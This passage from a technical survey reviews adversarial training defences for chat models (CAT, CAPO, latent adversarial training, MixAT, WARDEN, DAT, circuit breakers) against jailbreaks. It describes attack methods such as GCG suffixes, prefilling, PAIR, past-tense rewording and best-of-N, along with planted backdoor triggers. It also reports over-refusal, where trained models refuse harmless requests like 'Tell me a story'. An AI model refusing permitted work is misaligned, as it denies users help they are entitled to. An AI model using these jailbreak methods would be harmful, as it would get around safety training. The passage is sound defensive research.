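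Searching for attack prompts is also more useful when training methods that need less compute transfer badly to real text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tests defences on PasswordMatch, a password-checking task. Its prompts are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token GCG suffix can be nearly as long as the prompt. The suffixes succeeded 88% of the time against a model trained on perturbed activations and 52% of the time against one trained with the paper's own method. R2D2 was still the strongest defence on this task, although it was more than two years old.

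Suffix search is harder to justify for a general chat model, because users can reword a request in any way they like. Self-play matches that threat better and need not take longer than refusal training on fixed attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, self-play took 3 hours 32 minutes, including training on ordinary prompts, while refusal training took 3 hours 35 minutes.

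## Training chat models on perturbed embeddings and activations

The inner step of adversarial training can also perturb a chat model's embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did with text classifiers. This takes far less computation than searching for prompts, but the training is useful only if it also protects against attacks written in real text. It usually does for open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, but the protection varies by attack, and some models become much less useful.

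### Why continuous attacks need less computation

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to an embedding, but replacing a token changes the embedding much more, so the prediction may be wrong. GCG therefore runs the model on every shortlisted candidate, typically 512 per step, to find the best one. An attack on the embeddings can make the small change directly, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

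In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues report that the five GCG steps R2D2 runs on an attack prompt before each weight update take 2,570 passes through the model, while ten steps on the embeddings take 20. On one A100 GPU, a full weight update of Mistral 7B took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their own methods.

By the paper's count, a whole training run takes 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for the paper's main method, CAT, and 552,960 for a variant called CAPO. The paper's headline figure, a 299-fold reduction, is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is 708-fold. Both assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 weight updates, but the run that Mazeika and colleagues published made 500, which would lower the reductions to about 75-fold for CAPO and 177-fold for CAT. Even a 75-fold reduction makes adversarial training feasible for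 a group with a single GPU.

### Continuous adversarial training

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, starts from a chat model that already follows instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch with seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $t$.
2. Add a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the harmful request. Adjust these vectors in ten gradient steps so that the harmful answer becomes more likely.
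3. Compute a loss that is low when the model, given the perturbed request, favours the refusal over the harmful answer. Add the usual loss on the ordinary requests.
4. Update the weights to lower the total, and return to step 1.

If $e(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the request, each adjustment in step 2 is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(t\mid e(x)+\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

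Every number in the perturbation moves up or down by $\alpha$, whichever makes $t$ more likely, and no token's perturbation vector may grow longer than the radius $\epsilon$. CAT's attack is targeted, meaning that it pushes the model towards one particular harmful answer, whereas attacks on a classifier's embeddings usually just raise the loss on the correct label.

The loss in step 3, with $(x_u,y_u)$ an ordinary request and its answer, is

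$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\log p(r\mid e(x)+\delta)+\log p(t\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log p(y_u\mid x_u).$$

Suppose the harmful answer has a log-probability of −0.5 under attack and the refusal has −3. The first two terms add up to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If training lowers the harmful answer to −6 and raises the refusal to −0.2, the sum falls to 0.2 − 6 = −5.8.

The harmful answer's log-probability has no lower limit, so a model could keep lowering this loss long after the answer's probability had become negligible. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away term tended to dominate and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs of −5 for the harmful answer's term and 0.5 for the refusal's, beyond which further improvement counts only a thousandth as much. In the example, both terms have passed their cut-offs, so the loss would be about −4.5 and further improvement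 would barely reduce it.

R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, levels off by itself as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss with perturbed embeddings but could not find settings that made a model resistant to attacks and still somewhat useful.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench's training data, each paired with the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", and the ordinary requests came from UltraChat. To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues stored the model's weights as 4-bit numbers and used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the weights.

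### CAPO and the use of a reference model

CAPO adapts a method for training on preferences, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. It needs no ordinary requests. Instead it compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model, $p_0$, which sees the request without the perturbation:

$$h=\log\frac{p(r\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(t\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

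The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did. Training pushes $h$ towards a fixed value, which is 2 when $\beta$ = 0.25. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −1 and the harmful answer −4. With the attacked model's earlier values of −3 and −0.5, $h$ = −2 − 3.5 = −5.5 and the loss is 56.25. With the later values of −0.2 and −6, $h$ = 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 and the loss is 0.64.

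The model has now gone slightly past the target, so the next update would weaken its preference for the refusal. This makes cut-offs less necessary than in CAT. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the loss also implicitly limits the KL divergence from the original model, which is why they leave out the ordinary requests. But CAPO computes the loss only on harmful requests, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to other requests, and whether those stay the same has to be tested. In an early version, perturbing the reference model's input as well made training unstable.

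### Results on five chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. For each model, the table gives the attack success rate, the share of 40 harmless queries it answered, and its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test used for R2D2.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
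|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B, before | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, before | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
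| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, before | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 6.04 |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and settings indicate CAT.)

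Resistance to GCG and AutoDAN improved on every model, although none was trained on text attacks. Results against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, were less consistent. Its success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr but was still 77.5% on Mistral. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate, while CAPO reduced it to zero. Training on perturbed embeddings evidently protects a model against some rewordings, but the protection depends on the model in ways that the paper does not explain.

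The R2D2 model refuses some harmless requests, a weakness that is not reflected in its MT-Bench score. Most HarmBench requests are commands, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote harmless commands in the same style. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU don't usually reveal this problem because testers usually present the questions without the chat format. In chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and none of the other trained models in this test refused more than 20.

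When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without the perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, so the perturbations are essential to the gains. The researchers also attacked the embeddings of the finished models with no limit on the perturbation radius. The attack's loss fell to zero on every model, which indicates that the training had not simply hidden the gradient.

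They also compared several CAPO versions of Gemma and found that a model's loss under the embedding attack predicted its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so this is weak evidence that developers could test models with embedding attacks, which take less compute, instead of GCG.

### Perturbing activations

Embeddings are the first vectors that a transformer computes. Each layer then adds to a running vector for every token, known as the residual stream. Latent adversarial training perturbs these later vectors, called activations, instead of the embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that later layers represent concepts more abstractly. If a model represents a harmful request similarly however it is worded, perturbing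 its activations could trigger failures that no known prompt does. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible text, but Casper and colleagues accept this because they want resistance to unforeseen text, and outsiders cannot access the activations anyway.

Write $f$ for the layers below the perturbation and $g$ for those above it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

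The attack in this version is untargeted, meaning it makes the desired answer $y_i$ less likely without optimising for any particular bad one. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on early ones, layer 3 of 24 in a DeBERTa classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range in the current batch, to keep the attack from pushing them into regions the model never uses.

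The text classifier had to detect descriptions of people being injured, including in texts that humans had written to fool it. Perturbing activations improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance by only about 1% more than perturbing embeddings did. In another experiment, Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful text and on trojans, which are trigger words that produce a fixed nonsense reply. They then continued training on desirable text with perturbations to see what the model would forget. Perturbed activations removed the trojans better than perturbed embeddings on one data set and worse on another, and some settings made the trojans more persistent. None of their tests used jailbreaks.

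Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted and tested the training against jailbreaks. Their attack raises the probability of a harmful answer and lowers that of a refusal, and the training then reverses both effects. The attack perturbs only the tokens of the request. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they used four roughly evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation's length, which they chose by trying a range of values. For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

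The main comparison on Llama 3 8B includes refusal training on the same requests without perturbations, a control that the R2D2 experiments lacked. The last column adds perturbations of both the embeddings and the activations. Among the attacks, prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply for it, AutoPrompt is an older search for tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

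| | Before | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which became more successful. Adding the perturbations lowered all the remaining success rates, but compared with refusal training alone, it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and required nine times as many passes through the network. The table has no column for perturbing embeddings alone, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the activations contributed.

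Against Llama 2 trained with embedding perturbations alone, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time and GCG 1.9%, which left little room for improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding activation perturbations gave the best average resistance on this model, while using about a 700th of R2D2's passes and a 36th of its GPU hours.

These success rates also depend heavily on the judge. StrongREJECT, the judge used for the table, classified 8.9% of PAIR's attacks on the original Llama 3 as successful, while HarmBench's judge classified 54% as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar overall trends with both judges, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any single figure.

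They also compared targeted with untargeted perturbations on Llama 3. Training with untargeted perturbations reduced general performance less and, in most cases, made the model about as resistant or slightly less so. It worked much less well against prefilling and GCG. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model write anything other than the refusal, including nonsense, so the training may seldom expose the model to the start of a compliant answer. Prefilling supplies such a start, and GCG usually searches for a prompt that produces one.

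Targeted perturbations also helped against hidden triggers. In five models whose makers had planted a trigger that made them comply with harmful requests, ordinary preference training left the trigger largely working, and in one case strengthened it. Adding targeted perturbations to the same training greatly weakened the trigger in all five, even though the researchers did not use the trigger itself, which a search over prompts would have had to find first.

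### Adding text attacks to the embedding attack

An embedding perturbation keeps the number and order of the tokens and moves each one only a short way, so it cannot turn a request into a thoroughly reworded version of itself. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds changes to the text. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the inner step looks through a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of altered versions of the request for the one that makes the harmful answer most likely:

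$$\hat{x}=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)}\ \log p(t\mid x').$$

The outer step then applies CAT's loss to $\hat{x}$. The altered versions come from both token attacks and embedding perturbations, and the training data include paraphrases of the harmful requests, so the model trains on examples in regions that small perturbations of the original wording would never reach. Only some of the attacks are in real text, so training takes about as long as with CAT or CAPO.

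Zhang and colleagues tested MixAT and CAT against direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr 7B, these attacks succeeded on average 1.25% of the time against MixAT and 7.5% against a version of CAT they trained themselves. On Llama 3 8B, the averages were 3.1% and 6.3%. The averages do not include PAIR, whose adaptive rewriting would be a harder test of the paraphrases.

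### Why perturbed embeddings might protect against real text

CAT and related methods were in use before anyone had a theory of why training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks that people can type. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer one for a much simpler model, an extension of the linear transformer that Fu and colleagues used to study the length of attack suffixes.

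The model again predicts an answer from $N$ worked regression examples in its prompt, but an embedding matrix $W$ now transforms each input first. During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of every worked example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, a different attacker shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before $W$ transforms them. This second attack represents a real jailbreak because it changes the model's input.

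The result is an upper limit on the trained model's error under the second attack:

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ increases the denominator, which lowers the limit on the error. When $\sigma_{\min} = 1$, increasing $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the fraction and increasing it from 0 to 2 divides the fraction by 17, but a radius of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01%. The radius therefore has little effect unless it is at least comparable to the smallest singular value.

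This calculation holds the singular values fixed, but training with a different radius could also change $W$. Reducing the limit on the error does not guarantee a lower error. The proof also relies on much the same simplifying assumptions about the data and the loss as Fu and colleagues' earlier proof.

The theory also doesn't measure usefulness separately. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, $\epsilon^2$ appears inside a matrix inverse, so with $W$ fixed the prediction shrinks towards zero as the radius grows. A model that always predicts zero is useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything, yet it is perfectly stable under attack and satisfies the limit because its remaining error fits in the $O(1)$ term.

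Fu and Wang argue by analogy from regression to chat models. They point out that real models also embed tokens by multiplying with a matrix, and that both kinds of training perturb the embeddings of a sequence. But at test time, their attacker changes numbers by small amounts, while a real attacker replaces tokens or rewrites the request. The theory thus describes how resistance can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but does not prove that CAT protects a chat model against any particular jailbreak.

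The bound is lowest when no singular value of the embedding matrix is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to CAT's loss that grows with the spread of these values. They tested CAT and ER-CAT on six models. The win rates below again come from comparisons with Davinci003, and higher is better.

| Model | GCG success: before | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: before | CAT | ER-CAT |
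|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

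ER-CAT preserves much more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral and is somewhat more resistant to GCG on the other four models, though it loses 16 points of win rate on Llama 3.1. These results give the theory only limited support, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. When they varied the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0, neither resistance nor usefulness changed in a consistent direction. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the lower weight.

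The table also shows CAT reducing Mistral's performance more than it did in the earlier results. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, whereas its MT-Bench score fell by less than one point in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. But PAIR's success rate against this Mistral model also fell, from 77.5% to 12.2%. The two groups used different versions of Mistral and different cut-offs, so their models may have ended up at different points on the same trade-off between performance and robustness.

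### Giving hard cases more weight

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful requests. If a model resists most of them well and fails badly on a few, those few hardly affect the average. WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' method, leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the average with a weighted one. It looks for the weights that make the total loss as high as possible, without letting them stray too far from equal weights as measured by KL divergence. For losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$, this comes down to minimising

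$$\lambda\eta+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted divergence, $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ is a number that the method adjusts during training. The resulting weight of each request is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}},$$

which is a softmax over the losses with $\lambda+\kappa$ as its temperature.

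If four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. The last request's weight rises to 95% when $\lambda+\kappa=1$, but only to 33% when $\lambda+\kappa=10$. The KL divergence from equal weights is 1.12 when $\lambda+\kappa=1$ and 0.02 when $\lambda+\kappa=10$, so a limit of 0.1 would allow only the latter set of weights.

Zhang and colleagues either learned $\lambda$ along with the model's weights or solved for its best value in every batch. The second method adds little computation because $\lambda$ is the only unknown. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed worked substantially worse, presumably because the spread of the losses changes as the model improves.

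The largest gains came where many attacks still succeeded against the original method. On Mistral 7B, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63%, while the model stayed about as useful. On Zephyr 7B, the average fell from 22.62% to 12.13%. For CAT on Mistral, it fell from 10% to between 5.6% and 5.8%, depending on how WARDEN set $\lambda$.

Smaller gains are harder to interpret. On Zephyr, WARDEN improved CAT's average from 7.5% to 6.25% or 3.88%. But the model released by CAT's developers scored 5% in the same tests, so two runs of plain CAT differed by as much as some of the gains. As with MixAT, the averages leave out PAIR, which matters for Mistral because PAIR was the one attack whose success CAT hardly reduced on that model in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests.

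Putting more weight on hard cases can also make a model refuse too much. On Llama 3 8B, the CAT variant that learned $\lambda$ had an attack success rate of 0% but answered only 26 of the 40 harmless queries (65%). The variant that solved for $\lambda$ in each batch lowered the average attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%, and its usefulness stayed close to that of plain CAT. WARDEN reweights only the harmful requests, so it does not give more weight to harmless ones that the model has begun to refuse.

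### Choosing the layer, radius, steps and utility weight

A perturbation radius is meaningful only relative to the length of a model's embeddings, which differs between models. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to each model's average embedding length, using 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3-Mini under CAT, their main text gives 0.1 but their list of settings gives 0.3, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code. Fu and Wang used 0.05 for all six of their models, which may be one reason the loss in usefulness varied so much.

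Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven CAPO versions of Gemma with different values of the radius $\epsilon$ and of $\beta$. They conclude that a larger radius or a smaller $\beta$ makes the model more resistant and less useful, although their appendix describes the opposite trend for the radius. Models at one end of the range were resistant but not useful at all, and models at the other end were less resistant than the original Gemma.

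CAPO can work with one attack step instead of the usual ten. With a single step as long as the radius, it lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%. Ten steps had lowered it to 17.5%, a difference of four requests out of 40. The one-step version lost slightly more accuracy on knowledge tests. A developer could therefore use one step to try out other settings with less computation, and return to ten for the final run if the lost accuracy matters.

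Perturbing activations also requires choosing which layers to perturb, and no theory predicts the best choice. Casper and colleagues found by experiment that one early layer worked best, while Sheshadri and colleagues found that four spread through the network did. They used different attacks and tasks, so the results don't conflict. Casper and colleagues warn that results are sensitive to the layer and that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. They also found training on activations harder to configure than training on embeddings. CAT is easier, so it makes sense to start with it, especially since it is still unclear whether perturbing activations gives any separate benefit against jailbreaks.

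How well training preserves the original model's behaviour depends on the weight and form of the loss on ordinary requests. CAT gives this loss a weight of 1 and each of the two adversarial terms a weight of 0.5, and ordinary requests make up seven-eighths of its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to reproduce UltraChat's answers, but for Llama 3 they penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which generally gave better results. They suggest that imitating a data set can make a model worse if the model already writes better answers than those in the data set.

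Latent adversarial training fixes the balance between safety and usefulness in the weights, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train the model again. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a defence that shifts selected features of the activations while the model runs, and whose strength the operator can change at any time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but the adjustable defence preserved markedly more usefulness. On two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 7B, latent adversarial training made the models safer than the adjustable defence could. However, latent adversarial training had about twice as much training data.

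## Covering harmful requests that the training set lacks

MixAT's paraphrases widen the training set, but they cannot include every wording of a harmful request. Hu and colleagues argue that such gaps are why adversarially trained models still answer some harmful requests written in the past tense or in another language.

There is strong evidence that putting harmful requests into the past tense can get around a model's defences. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests this way, with 20 attempts at each. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt drew a harmful answer. Against the R2D2 model, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained on GCG suffixes, the success rate rose from 23% for the original requests to 98%. With a different judge model, the rise was from 21% to 56%,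 so its exact size is uncertain.

The evidence on translation is weaker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion themselves write that ordinary safety training tends to carry over to other languages. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a multilingual attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against R2D2, compared with 16.5% for requests with no attack.

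A developer can fill a gap in the training set directly, but only after someone has found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of harmless borderline requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

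### Two errors in adversarial training

Hu and colleagues trace the failures of adversarial training to two errors. The optimisation error occurs when the inner step fails to find the worst perturbation of a prompt, so the model trains against an attack that is too weak. The approximation error occurs when the training prompts are a poor sample of what people might write. CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT mainly address the optimisation error.

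Write $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ for the loss on prompt $x$ and harmful answer $y$ under the worst permitted perturbation. The empirical risk is the average of this loss over the $n$ pairs in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The population risk is its average over $q$, the distribution of all such pairs in natural language:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta),\qquad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

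Training lowers $R_{\text{emp}}$, but the developer wants a low $R_{\text{pop}}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained no past-tense prompts and $q$ contained many, there would be a gap between the two even with a perfect inner search.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates additional prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right and so produces an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in a missing part anywhere in a text, so it can also work backwards from an answer to prompts that might have led to it. DAT has four steps:

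1. Take the harmful answers that accompany HarmBench's training requests.
2. For each answer, generate 1,000 prompts with LLaDA 8B, an open diffusion language model.
3. Try these prompts on the model that needs protection, score its replies with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour.
4. Apply CAT to the 1,600 prompts that remain, with a KL penalty on ordinary conversations.

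Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's cut-offs and its limit on the perturbation radius, so only the number of attack steps limits the inner attack. They made the same changes to the CAT model in their comparison.

The generated prompts vary the wording of requests for known harmful answers. They do not add new kinds of harm, so DAT still depends on a good initial list of harmful behaviours.

### A bound on the coverage error

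Hu and colleagues justify the generator with a bound. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the risk when the harmful answers still come from $q$ but the diffusion model writes the prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for an answer, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of prompts can differ between the two distributions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no prompts in common.

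For any one answer, the two average losses differ by at most $2M$ times the distance between the prompt distributions, and averaging over the answers proves the bound. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=0.9$, they differ by at most 9, which is hardly informative because two averages between −5 and 5 never differ by more than 10.

The assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small is hard to satisfy. If 20% of the real prompts for some answer are in the past tense and the generator never writes in the past tense, the distance for that answer is at least 0.2, however good the other prompts are. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because the real distribution of harmful prompts is unknown.

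The experiments also differ from the theorem's setup. DAT trains on 16 selected prompts per behaviour, whereas $R_{\text{diff}}$ averages over every prompt the generator could produce. The loss also has no limit $M$, because Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that would have imposed one.

A more basic problem is that the population risk is an average, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 1,000 still works, the average risk may be tiny, but even someone who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Hu and colleagues reply that a limited training budget is best spent on the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers. That priority is reasonable, but a low population risk still doesn't rule out successful attacks.

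### Circuit breakers as a comparison

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with circuit breakers, a defence introduced by Zou and colleagues that changes a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. The developer therefore needs examples of harmful outputs but doesn't have to cover the attacks that could produce them.

Let $h_0$ stand for the activations of the original model and $h$ for those of the model in training. For harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the loss is

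$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|_2 .$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, which usually prevents the model from continuing coherently. The second term preserves the activations for ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

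Zou and colleagues reported that the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the embeddings. Schwinn also helped develop DAT.

### Results against five attacks

Hu and colleagues tested the defences on 100 harmful behaviours from the public collection JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that rely on many attempts. The direct attack samples 1,000 replies to the unchanged request. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of the request with random changes, such as scrambled words or changed capitals. Inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. Every attack counts as successful if at least one attempt works.

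The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Mean" is the simple average across the five attacks, "worst" is the worst-case rate, and the last column gives the rate of compliance with XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Mean | Worst | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 59.8 | 100 | 66.0 |
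| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 21.0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 23.8 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 34.6 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 17.4 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 10.0 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 72.2 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 25.2 | 93 | 54.4 |
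| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 16.4 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 4.4 | 18 | 46.4 |

For MixAT on Llama, the mean success rate across the five attacks is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 77)/5 = 17.4%, but an attacker who can use all five succeeds on 77% of the behaviours. Adding another weak attack to the test would lower the mean without making the model safer.

The average success rate of attacks on circuit breakers depends heavily on which attacks are included. Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B with 13 attacks. The reduction in attack success ranged from 24% for an attack spread over several turns of conversation to 100% for one that disguises the request in a cipher, and was 78% for a multilingual attack. Zou and colleagues' average success rate of 3.8% did not include best-of-N, an attack that succeeded 56% of the time in Hu and colleagues' tests.

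DAT has the lowest worst-case rate on both models, but it also makes them refuse more. On Llama, XSTest compliance fell by the same amount as with CAT, so the generated prompts added no measurable over-refusal. On Qwen, compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, 8 points below CAT. General knowledge declined little. MMLU was unchanged on Llama and 1.6 points lower on Qwen, though Qwen also lost 4.6 points on an easy science test.

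Circuit breakers appear to avoid over-refusal on XSTest, but Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the training data, so Hu and colleagues do not count this score as a fair comparison. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that circuit breakers increased over-refusal on harmless borderline questions from OR-Bench. Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 7.4% of them before any defence, 38.4% after latent adversarial training and 49.0% with circuit breakers.

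### Which parts of DAT matter

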